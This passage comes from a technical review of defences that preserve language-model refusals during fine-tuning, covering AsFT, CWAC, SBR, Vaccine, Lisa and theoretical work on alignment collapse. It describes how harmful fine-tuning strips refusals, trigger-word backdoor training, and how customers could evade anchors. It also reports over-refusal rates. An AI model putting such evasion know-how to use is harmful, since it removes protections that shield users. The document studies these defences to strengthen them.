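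The harm ratings remain high in these runs too. After GSM8K training, 24% of the Llama model's replies to AdvBench received a top harm rating with RefusalGuard, compared with 42% with LoRA. Attack success on Llama with RefusalGuard was also slightly higher after harmless training than after training on the ten harmful examples. One would expect the opposite, which is what happened with LoRA. The harmless runs may have involved many more training steps. They did not include edits without the penalty, so they can't show how much of the protection came from the penalty.

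### Anchoring the weights alone

The simplest way to avoid choosing hidden states is to constrain the weights. AsFT does this with a direction that comes from safety training itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of the safety-trained model that its developers made from it. They treat the difference $d$ as the alignment direction. If $C$ is the projection onto $d$, the training loss becomes

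$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The model can move freely along the alignment direction but pays for moving away from it. This requires the pretrained weights, which Llama's and Qwen's developers publish but some others do not.

To justify the penalty, Yang and colleagues moved each model's weights in a straight line and measured how far they could go before safety failed. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run. The ratio was 44 for Qwen2 and 67 for Gemma 2. Harmful updates were also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006.

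Most perpendicular directions may still be harmless. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0085, and earlier research found that models stay safe when their weights move moderately far along random directions. If $d$ is a single direction, almost any useful update also lies outside it, so the penalty applies to nearly every change in the weights. The formula could also mean that $C$ projects onto the column space of the matrix $d$, but if $d$ is square and has full rank, that would leave nothing to penalize.

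In one of the paper's experiments, penalizing changes along the alignment direction, instead of those perpendicular to it, left harmful scores high at every penalty strength. This is weak evidence that the direction matters, because harmful updates have almost no component along it and the penalty therefore barely constrained them. A fairer comparison would be an equally strong penalty on the whole update.

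Yang and colleagues found no loss of learning in their own tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on four tasks with 10% harmful examples, and AsFT lowered the average harmful score (the percentage of unsafe replies) from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. Two later studies, Peng, Zhang and colleagues' *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), compared AsFT with their own methods and obtained different results on mathematics. *Beyond Average Safety* averaged three runs for each setting and made half of the training data harmful.

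| Study and model | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, AsFT | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | 56.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | 52.2 | 20.3 | 70.8 | 57.4 |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 66.7 | 23.8 | 75.9 | 40.4 |
| Peng and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 79.8 | 45.6 | 72.1 | 39.8 |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 47.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
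| *Beyond Average Safety*, Qwen-3.5 4B | 63.7 | 34.8 | 63.3 | 13.8 |
| *Beyond Average Safety*, Qwen-3.5 9B | 68.1 | 52.9 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| *Beyond Average Safety*, Llama-3.1 8B | 89.4 | 79.6 | 35.5 | 20.5 |

In the Qwen-3.5 4B run, the model had a harmful score of 35.0% and an accuracy of 17.0% before fine-tuning. With AsFT it ended at 34.8% and 13.8%, so the penalty kept the model safe by letting it change very little. On sentiment classification, which the model could already do, the same penalty reduced accuracy by only two points. We would expect these results if AsFT restrains nearly all changes to the weights. *Beyond Average Safety* used AsFT's published strength of 1, and a weaker penalty might have allowed more learning. Yang and colleagues report that any strength from 0.1 to 10 works, but that range comes from their own tasks.

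### Constraining weights and features together

Peng and colleagues note that a layer's output can change because its weights change or because its inputs do. They argue that constraining only one still lets the other change the output. Their method, CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints), constrains both.

The weight constraint applies to the matrix that writes each MLP's output back into the residual stream. Peng and colleagues collect the inputs to this matrix while the original model refuses a set of harmful prompts, and make them the columns of $X$. They want any change $\Delta W$ to satisfy $\Delta W X = 0$, which keeps the matrix's output on those inputs the same. They find the directions along which these inputs have almost no component, build the projection $\Pi$ onto those directions, and replace each update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,\Pi$.

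Suppose the inputs have two entries and every harmful prompt produces a multiple of $(1, 0)$. Then $\Pi$ sets the first column of any update to zero and keeps the second, so the update can't change the output for $(1, 0)$ but can change the output for a task input such as $(1, 1)$.

This guarantee holds only if the inputs stay the same, but training can still change them by updating the attention weights. The update can also move partly out of the permitted directions, because Peng and colleagues project the gradient before their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each entry separately.

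The second constraint is an activation anchor on selected features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single features are often easier to interpret than single entries of the state. Peng and colleagues train one on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refuses. They select the 100 features that matter most on harmful prompts. At each training step they run the current model on a batch of harmful prompts and penalize the squared change in those features:

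$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert z_\theta(p_b) - z_0(p_b) \rVert^2$$

Here $z_\theta(p_b)$ and $z_0(p_b)$ are the selected features of prompt $p_b$ in the current and original models, and $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch. This penalty uses harmful prompts, as does the whole-state anchor of Lu and colleagues, while ProCon and RefusalGuard compute their penalties on the task data.

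In the main experiments, Peng and colleagues fully fine-tuned four models on harmless data for sentiment, news topics and mathematics. CWAC cut the average harmful score from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama-2, from 66.0% to 9.8% in Llama-3, from 64.5% to 24.2% in Mistral and from 42.2% to 10.1% in Gemma 2. Average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning.

Separate runs tested each constraint alone. The table gives the harmful score and then accuracy, both averaged over the three tasks. Two averages differ from the paper's because the printed averages do not match its scores for the individual tasks.

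| Model | Ordinary | Weights only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50.2 / 82.8 | 14.5 / 80.1 | 19.6 / 82.9 | 12.8 / 84.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.2 / 84.4 | 17.1 / 81.0 | 19.7 / 80.5 | 10.9 / 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 / 83.9 | 19.2 / 82.2 | 31.9 / 82.1 | 23.8 / 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 / 85.0 | 17.0 / 82.8 | 20.0 / 82.5 | 10.1 / 87.7 |

Either constraint alone removed at least half of the harmful replies, and the weight constraint did better than the feature penalty in all four models. In Mistral, the weight constraint alone also beat the combination on every task. In Llama-2, the combination was less than two points better on average, and worse on sentiment. Using both helped sizably only in Llama-3 and Gemma 2. These results suggest that two constraints can help, but they don't support the argument that a single constraint must fail.

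Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3 on news topics gave a harmful score of 65.5% in the main experiments and 44.3% in these runs, though the training should have been the same. The accuracy figures are also hard to explain. Adding the feature penalty to the weight constraint raised Llama-3's accuracy on mathematics from 62.3% to 72.3%, although an extra restriction would normally make a task harder to learn. Llama-2 reached 70.8% on GSM8K after ordinary training here, but only 32.2% in Du and colleagues' study and 23.8% in Yang and colleagues'. The studies may have scored the answers differently.

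Most of the computing time CWAC adds comes before training. Preparing the autoencoder took about 6.5 hours on one data-center GPU, and computing the projections for Llama-2 took 18 minutes. Each training epoch then took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42. A developer can reuse both components for every later fine-tuning run of the same original model. Peng and colleagues tested mainly explicit harmful requests, so it is unclear whether CWAC also protects against the kind of jailbreaks that still succeeded against ProCon.

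## Stress tests with harmful training data

Every penalty described so far rests on the assumption that a model which stays near the original in some measurable way will also keep refusing. Lu and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples with a penalty on either the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' weights or the distance between their hidden states. In both tests, the penalized distance stayed small but the model stopped refusing.

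### Constant distance, rising harm

The first penalty applied to the weights. Between training steps 60 and 600, their distance from the original weights hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. This score is the percentage of replies to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model classifies as harmful. Training without a penalty on a harmless task, judging the sentiment of movie reviews, moved the weights more than twice as far.

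The second penalty applied to the hidden states at all layers. Drift was about 35 at both step 120 and step 480, less than the harmless task caused. The harmful score rose from 12% to 59%.

The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model computes $(4, 1)$ on a harmful prompt, with refusal as the first coordinate. The states $(4, 4)$ and $(1, 1)$ are both at distance 3 from it, but the first keeps all of the refusal coordinate and the second has lost three quarters of it. Training can move the state from the first to the second along a circle without changing the distance, while a penalty on the refusal coordinate alone would rise from 0 to 9. Lu and colleagues did not test that kind of penalty, so their results are not direct evidence against ProCon or RefusalGuard.

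The tests show that a model's distance from the original is a poor gauge of its safety, but they don't show that a tighter limit would fail. At a distance of zero the model is the original, so some limit must work, though perhaps only one that also prevents useful learning. The penalty on hidden states in the stress test may have been weak. Its strength was 0.5, and Lu and colleagues' own method, which also penalizes squared distances between hidden states, gave poor protection at strengths of 5 or less, although the two scales may not match. Lu and colleagues also do not say which texts they used to compare the states.

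*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports a similar mismatch after harmless training on code, finance and medical data. It measures the similarity of hidden states with centered kernel alignment, where 1 is a perfect match. The average stayed above 0.988, but the finance model's attack success rate rose from 4.5% before fine-tuning to 81% after.

### Many routes to the same behavior

Lu and colleagues attribute their results to redundancy. A large model has so many weights that many internal configurations produce the same harmful answers. If a defense blocks one of them, training reaches another that satisfies the constraint.

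To support this, they restricted training to weight changes of the form $\Delta W = ba^{\top}$, where $a$ is a fixed random vector and only $b$ is trained. The harmful score still exceeded 65% for each of eight random choices of $a$. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, the gradient for $b$ is $Ga$, which is zero only if $a$ lies in the null space of $G$. A random vector almost never does, so there is nearly always a first training step that makes harmful answers more likely. This argument doesn't show how far training can continue from there, because that depends on the curvature of the loss.

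The eight weight changes were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of independent routes, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. Even unrelated weight changes could weaken the same refusal direction in the hidden states. The experiment is therefore a better argument against blocking particular weight changes than against anchoring activations.

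*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides independent evidence of redundancy. It examined six models after training on 100 harmful examples. The researchers replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the original model's, then ran the remaining layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 was the earliest layer tested where this restored at least half of the refusals. When they repeated the training with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the refusal rate on harmful requests still fell from 92–96% to at most 1%, and the earliest layer where they could restore refusals moved to 27 or 28. Freezing also failed in the other five models.

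Redundancy seems to vary between models, though. When only the last four layers could change, Llama 3.1 8B again stopped refusing, and a safety classifier rated 70–75% of its replies unsafe. Qwen2.5 14B refused at most 3% of requests under this restriction, but no more than 2% of its replies were rated unsafe. OLMo 2 13B still refused 57–69% of requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which Lu and colleagues used for their stress tests, may be unusually able to rebuild harmful answers in its last layers.

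### Anchoring the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the model's final hidden state, which every route to a harmful answer must pass through. That state sets the score of each possible next token, so a model can't begin a harmful answer unless the state changes.

Before fine-tuning, the developer chooses a few harmful prompts and runs the original model on them. For each prompt, the developer stores the last layer's hidden state at the last token, which the model uses to predict the first token of its reply. With eight prompts and 4,096 entries per state, this comes to 32,768 numbers. At every training step, the model being trained processes the same prompts, and the loss increases with the average squared distance between its states and the stored ones. The developer doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

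The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for 20 epochs. Most tasks had 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives harmful scores and task scores averaged over sentiment, news topics, mathematics and general instructions. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model learned to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger word. All figures are percentages.

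| Method | Harmful score | Task score | Harmful score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 | 65.7 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 | 63.2 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 | 31.4 |
| First-token constraint | 25.1 | 76.0 | 16.9 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 | 4.7 |

SBR did far better than the alternatives and matched ordinary fine-tuning on task scores. The trigger result is especially encouraging because the anchor prompts did not contain the trigger. However, Lu and colleagues don't report task scores before fine-tuning, so we can't rule out that some tasks required the model to learn little.

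SBR kept its advantage when 5% to 30% of the training examples were harmful. Its harmful score averaged 6.4% on Llama, 6.1% on Qwen2.5 7B and 7.3% on Gemma 1.1 7B. When training continued for 50 epochs, SBR's score remained stable, but the scores of other defenses passed 30% within the first ten.

The comparison with Vaccine on Qwen seems to contain a copying error. Three of Vaccine's four harmful scores there are identical to its scores on Llama, and the average printed for Qwen fits only the Llama figures. This doesn't affect SBR's scores.

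### What Vaccine, Booster and Lisa constrain

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, proposed that harmful training breaks refusals by causing drift in hidden states. Their method acts earlier, while the developer is still teaching the model to refuse. At each step it finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the hidden states that most increases the loss on refusal examples, then trains the weights $w$ to refuse despite that change:

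$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{refusal}}(w, \epsilon)$$

The number $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The model is then meant to tolerate the drift that a customer's data causes later. Vaccine doesn't restrict the customer's training run, so the stress test on hidden states challenges Vaccine's underlying idea more than the method itself.

*Booster* (2024) also acts during safety training. It simulates one training step on harmful data, measures how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers, and trains the model to make this drop smaller. The model should then learn less per step from a customer's harmful examples.

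*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead works during the customer's fine-tuning, alternating between training on refusal examples and training on the customer's data. In each phase, a penalty limits how far the weights move from where they were at the last switch between phases, so the model can still move away from the original a little at a time. Lu and colleagues nonetheless describe Lisa as holding the weights near those of the safe model.

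None of these methods anchors activations to the original model during the customer's training, so their poor results are weak evidence about such anchors. Vaccine's result isn't surprising either. The Vaccine paper reported reductions in harmful score of up to 9.8 points compared with standard safety training, and Lu and colleagues found a reduction of 8.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

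Other comparisons broadly agree that Lisa resists heavily contaminated data better than Vaccine. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), when 30% of the examples mixed into a general instruction dataset were harmful, Lisa had an attack success rate of 18.6%, while Vaccine and ordinary fine-tuning both had 38.5%. On harmless data, Lisa did worse, with rates of up to 39%, compared with 12–25% for the other two.

Such rankings depend on settings and measures. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that both Vaccine and Booster need careful tuning and can fail without it. Lu and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommend. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a model trained with Booster refused 50% of harmful requests after contaminated fine-tuning, and one trained with Vaccine 30%. A combination of the two refused only 20%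 but had the best score for harmful content. All three had refused every request before fine-tuning, so a test at release would not have shown these differences.

T-Vaccine, a variant that concentrates on the layers most relevant to safety, has done well in an independent test. *TamperBench* (2026) reimplemented it on Llama-2 7B and measured a harmfulness rate of 7% after training with 10% harmful data, compared with the 15% its developers had reported.

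*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports an attack success rate of 99% for Vaccine after harmless medical training, compared with 14% for ordinary fine-tuning. It attributes the high rate to Vaccine changing hidden states in the direction that increases the task loss. In the original method, the changes increase the loss on refusal examples instead, so the experiment may have applied Vaccine at a different stage than its developers intended.

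### Is the last layer decisive?

Lu and colleagues also tried their penalty at other layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful score was 76.8% with the anchor at layer 2 and fell gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. They argue that when the anchor is at an earlier layer, the layers after it can rebuild the harmful answer.

This is plausible because the freezing experiments show that the last few layers of this model alone can remove refusals. But the penalty's strength may also explain the ablation result. Hidden states usually get longer as each layer adds to them, so a change of the same relative size produces a smaller squared distance in an early layer. If the strength was 50 for every layer, the early anchors were effectively weaker. Repeating the test with a strength tuned for each layer would separate the two explanations. Anchoring several layers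 at once would also help, because the later anchors would oppose any rebuilding.

Other results suggest that the choice of layer matters less than this ablation implies. Du and colleagues found that ProCon worked worse on the last layer alone than on all layers, although they penalized changes along one direction, on harmless training texts. In the stress test, anchoring the hidden states at all layers, presumably including the last, still failed. Unlike both, SBR compares the models on harmful prompts, so its success may be due as much to those prompts as to the choice of layer.

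The redundancy argument also applies to SBR. Rank-16 LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million trainable parameters, but SBR constrains only 32,768 values. Many settings of those parameters must therefore reproduce the eight stored states but make the model behave differently on other requests. Matching a stored state exactly guarantees the original probabilities only for the first token of the reply to that prompt. SBR relies on the anchor's effect generalizing to all later tokens and all other prompts.

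### From one prompt to other requests

In Lu and colleagues' tests, anchoring on a single randomly chosen prompt was enough to lower the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%, and this held over three draws. They used eight prompts because that gave the highest task accuracy and added only 7% to training time. With 16 or more, training took 18 to 39% longer.

To explain why anchoring one prompt is enough, Lu and colleagues measured distances between final hidden states in the original model. The anchor was a request for bomb-making instructions. Its average squared distance from 100 other harmful requests was about 2.5, compared with about 6.8 from 100 movie-review prompts. They conclude that harmful requests share a small region, so anchoring one also constrains those near it, while harmless prompts are far enough away that their hidden states can still change.

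This pattern may have a simpler explanation. The final state at this position determines the first token of the reply. The original model opens most replies to harmful requests with the same few words, and replies to movie-review prompts with a label such as "positive". Prompts that lead to the same opening will have similar states, whatever else the model has computed about them. The clustering therefore suggests that the anchor can preserve the opening of a refusal on many prompts, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the reply.

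The training examples and test requests also came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, but did not overlap. Some of the 24 possible anchor prompts are mild, such as a question about the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery. The original model may answer such a question, in which case anchoring on it would preserve an answer rather than a refusal.

### A harder test on code models

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tested SBR in a harsher setting. The researchers trained five models on 300 examples, all harmful, at 20 times the learning rate Lu and colleagues had used, then measured attack success on three benchmarks of requests for malicious code. The table gives the average over all models and benchmarks, and then the result for Llama 3.1 8B on the cybersecurity part of HarmBench, both in percent.

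| Method | Average of five models | Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.0 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| Vaccine | 93.9 | 98.0 |
| SBR | 73.1 | 48.5 |
| Lisa | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| SafeHold | 23.1 | 14.1 |

SBR's average looks poor partly because the original models already complied with about half of these requests, and anchoring to the original can't be expected to reduce compliance below that level. SBR prevented about half of the average increase in attack success and about two thirds of the increase for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench. Lisa and SafeHold can improve on the original because they train the model directly on refusals.

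The same study suggests why SBR protected less here. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful code, a Qwen coding model still had at least a 90% chance of opening its reply with a refusal for 32 harmful requests, but 22 of the 32 replies went on to provide harmful content. SBR anchors only the state that predicts the first token, so it doesn't directly prevent a reply from becoming harmful later.

Tests of SafeHold's two components support this explanation. The first component, a KL penalty on the first token's probabilities computed on eight harmful prompts, gave an attack success rate of 71.9% when used alone, almost the same as SBR's. The penalty anchors the output at the same position where SBR anchors the full hidden state, so anchoring the hidden state there seems to add little. The second component, training on a complete refusal, gave a rate of 43.3% alone and 23.1% with the penalty.

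### Over-refusal

Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their harmless prompts were movie reviews, news articles, math problems and general instructions, most of which are nothing like harmful requests. A harder test would use questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the anchor's effect spreads to all prompts near the stored ones, it is most likely to affect harmless prompts like these.

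*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tests models on 249 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. With SBR, Llama 3.2 3B refused 9.2% of them, compared with 7.6% before fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B refused 20.5%, compared with 0.4%.

The second increase is large, but SBR probably didn't cause it, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful data raised the rate to 48.6%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the five models overall refused 59% of the safe prompts and complied with 95% of the harmful requests. This behavior is hard to explain unless the training badly damaged the models or the judge misclassified many replies. A cleaner test would compare over-refusal after harmless fine-tuning with and without SBR.

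### Customers who know about the anchor

A customer who wants to remove refusals might adapt the training data to the defense. Lu and colleagues did not test SBR against this. The data in their trigger experiment hide the harmful behavior from ordinary tests, but were not designed to get around an anchor at the last token of the prompt. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) shows that the form of the data also matters. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B produced attack success rates of up to 83.3% when harmful content was part of otherwise harmless examples. Lu and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, put harmful and harmless content in separate examples.

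*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested freezing the first 18 layers of Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning on 100 examples. The model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8–14% when 15% were. Freezing layers may therefore help a company whose customers sometimes upload a few bad examples by mistake, but it gives little protection against someone who chooses the share of harmful data. SBR tolerated larger shares in Lu and colleagues' tests, but nobody chose the data in those tests to defeat it.

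Like the other training penalties, SBR works only while the provider controls the training run. A customer who receives the fine-tuned weights can continue training without it.

The provider of a hosted service could make SBR harder to anticipate by drawing new anchor prompts for every run, which would require only one pass of the original model over each prompt. A customer would not know which prompts the anchor used, but would still know that it constrained only the start of the reply.

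## Theory of why constraints fail or hold

Fine-tuning on a customer's data can disturb refusals even when the data have nothing to do with safety. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training can start in a harmless direction and still curve toward the weights that matter for safety.

### Why random changes should be harmless

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses on a set of safety prompts. The safety loss is how far this average falls after fine-tuning. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, it is approximately

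$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much the model's output probabilities on the safety prompts change when the weights move in a given direction. If only a few directions have a strong effect, only movement along those directions does much damage.

Suppose that fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. If $d$ of the $n$ possible directions are sensitive, they receive on average a share $d/n$ of the squared length of the change. With 100 sensitive directions among 8 billion parameters, that share is

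$$\frac{100}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{80{,}000{,}000}$$

Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals. A random change to the weights would hardly ever do so, because it would barely move them in the directions that affect refusals. Fine-tuning differs because the task determines the direction of training, and the weights that produce refusals also produce other text.

### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

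The explanation depends on three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means that a small number of directions account for nearly all of $F$. Initial orthogonality means that the task's first gradient has almost no component in those directions. Curvature coupling means that, as the weights move, the change in the gradient has an $F$-weighted component of at least $\gamma$ in those directions.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at the original weights $\theta_0$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

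$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change a safety-sensitive weight even when the initial gradient doesn't affect it. Let $s$ be the safety-sensitive weight and $w$ a task weight, both starting at zero, with task loss $-w - csw$ and $c > 0$. The gradient with respect to $s$ is zero at first, so only $w$ moves. Once $w$ is positive, raising $s$ also lowers the task loss. Early in training, $w \approx t$, where $t$ is training time, so $s \approx ct^2/2$. A safety loss of $\lambda s^2/2$ therefore grows as $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. With $c = 0.2$, $s$ is about 0.1 at $t = 1$ and 0.4 at $t = 2$, so the safety loss is about 16 times as large at $t = 2$.

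Springer and colleagues' general result is a lower bound on early safety loss that grows with $t^4$, where $t$ is training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16. If the first gradient already points partly in sensitive directions, the damage starts sooner and the loss grows with $t^2$, so doubling the time multiplies it by 4.

### What the experiments tested

To test whether sensitivity is low-rank, Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. An estimate from 100 examples can have at most 100 directions with nonzero sensitivity, so it was bound to show some concentration. The steep drop in sensitivity within those 100 directions is better evidence.

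In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the strongest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, but 27% for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) also finds that different refusal examples change the weights in nearly the same few directions.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with $F$. The table gives the harmful score on AdvBench, on a scale of 1 to 5.

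| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Math, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
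| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally higher for the bad-advice and openly harmful data than for the benign data, although the chosen Alpaca examples did not stand out. With LoRA, overlap and harmful score were not clearly related.

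These results do not test the fourth-power law. The overlap score uses the final change in the weights, so it doesn't measure whether the path was curved. The researchers did not measure $\gamma$, which would have required too much computing, and did not track safety loss over time. Llama's score with LoRA was no higher after training on summaries or math than before, although the researchers describe degradation as inevitable under their conditions.

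### How realistic are the assumptions?

The derivation assumes that the original model gives every ideal response exactly the right probability. Real models fall well short of this, as the original models' refusal rates in Seth and colleagues' tests show. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one, but that still requires that no small change to the original model would improve safety to first order. If some such change would improve safety, fine-tuning might happen to make it.

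The proof for small steps also has a gap. The bound is a $t^4$ term minus an error that can be as large as a constant times $t^3$, which is larger when $t$ is small. The stated conditions therefore don't guarantee a positive bound at the start of training. If the first step had exactly no effect on the safety outputs, the $t^3$ error would vanish, but other $t^4$ terms would remain and might partly cancel the bound's $t^4$ term.

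The fourth-power law also fits the timing poorly. Springer and colleagues use it to explain sudden failures, including one that other researchers saw within five training steps, but fourth-power growth starts very slowly. After 5 of 100 steps, it has reached less than a hundred-thousandth of its final value. If movement into sensitive directions grew with $t^2$, only 4% of it would occur in the first fifth of training. In Asif and Amiri's run on harmful examples, about 40% of the drift in the refusal subspace occurred in that first fifth. Du and colleagues also saw the fastest drift in the first epoch of benign training. Both studies measured hidden states instead of weights, but such early drift looks more like the result of direct overlap between task and safety than of a slow curve toward the sensitive directions.

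*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect direct overlap between the weight changes that teach useful skills and those that teach harmful behavior. The paper identifies the main directions in which safety training changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Keeping only the part of a later update that lay in these directions preserved more of the update's effect than keeping a random part of equal size, whether the update taught math or harmful answers. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples reduced both math accuracy and harmfulness.

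They also compared hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts and found that the most active directions overlapped. Two sets of harmful prompts were not always more alike than a harmful and a harmless set. This doesn't rule out a distinct refusal direction, because a direction can control refusal without being among the most active. The weight results are a bigger problem for methods such as AsFT, because they suggest that the directions that matter for safety also matter for general learning.

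### Penalties recomputed at every step

Springer and colleagues object to defenses that identify the sensitive directions once and then keep updates away from them. They argue that training will curve back toward those directions unless the defense keeps tracking them. However, their theorem describes training with no defense. If a method removes the sensitive component from every update, the weights never move along the original sensitive directions, however curved the task loss is. The remaining danger is that other directions become sensitive. Springer and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, but don't calculate how much it would harm a run with a defense.

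This objection applies less to a penalty on hidden states, because each step compares the current model's states with the original's. The penalty therefore responds to a change whether the slope or the curvature of the task loss caused it. In the two-weight example, adding a penalty of $10s^2/2$ reduces $s$ at time 2 from about 0.4 to 0.04, which cuts the safety loss by about 99%. The weight $s$ still drifts, but after a short initial phase it grows in proportion to $t$ instead of $t^2$.

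This example applies the penalty directly to the sensitive weight, whereas a real activation anchor constrains hidden states. Another appendix connects the two by showing that if the activations and error signals that matter for safety lie in $r$ directions of a $d$-entry state, then $F$ for a $d$ by $d$ matrix has at most $rd$ active directions. For $r = 4$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is 16,384 out of 16.8 million, or about 0.1%. Concentration in hidden states therefore implies concentration in the weights, but this does not establish that drift in hidden states follows the fourth-power law.

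Anchors such as ProCon and RefusalGuard protect directions chosen at the start, which can go out of date. A whole-state anchor avoids this problem, but Lu and colleagues' redundancy argument still applies to states it doesn't compare. Updating the directions may not help, because *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that updated refusal directions were unstable.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tested a partly adaptive penalty on guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. The penalty compares hidden states on safety prompts at every training step, along 32 fixed directions per layer. It updates each direction's weight every 50 steps and adjusts its overall strength during training. The guard model Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before training on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Afterward it refused none without the penalty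 and 15 with it.

This is encouraging, but the unprotected model gave incoherent answers to all 20 prompts, so the penalty may have prevented a general breakdown more than a specific loss of refusals. The direction weights also measure how active each direction is, not the curvature of the loss. Answering the objection directly would require comparing fixed directions with ones that the method updates during training.

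### Explanations based on outputs

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models still recognize harm but no longer act on that recognition by refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, 256 extra safety examples brought Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples then raised it to 83.0%. Using the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training still raised it to 54.2%. This supports Springer and colleagues' view that a first training step that looks harmless gives limited protection.

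The curvature measurements fit that theory less well. Additional safety training had made the output probabilities on refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers, whereas under the theory, aligned models should lie in a sharply curved region. The model's confidence in its refusals may explain part of this low sensitivity. For a choice between two tokens, sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one token. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Sensitivity may therefore be low at first and rise as the model becomes less certain. After benign training, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals in the last layer's MLP output matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

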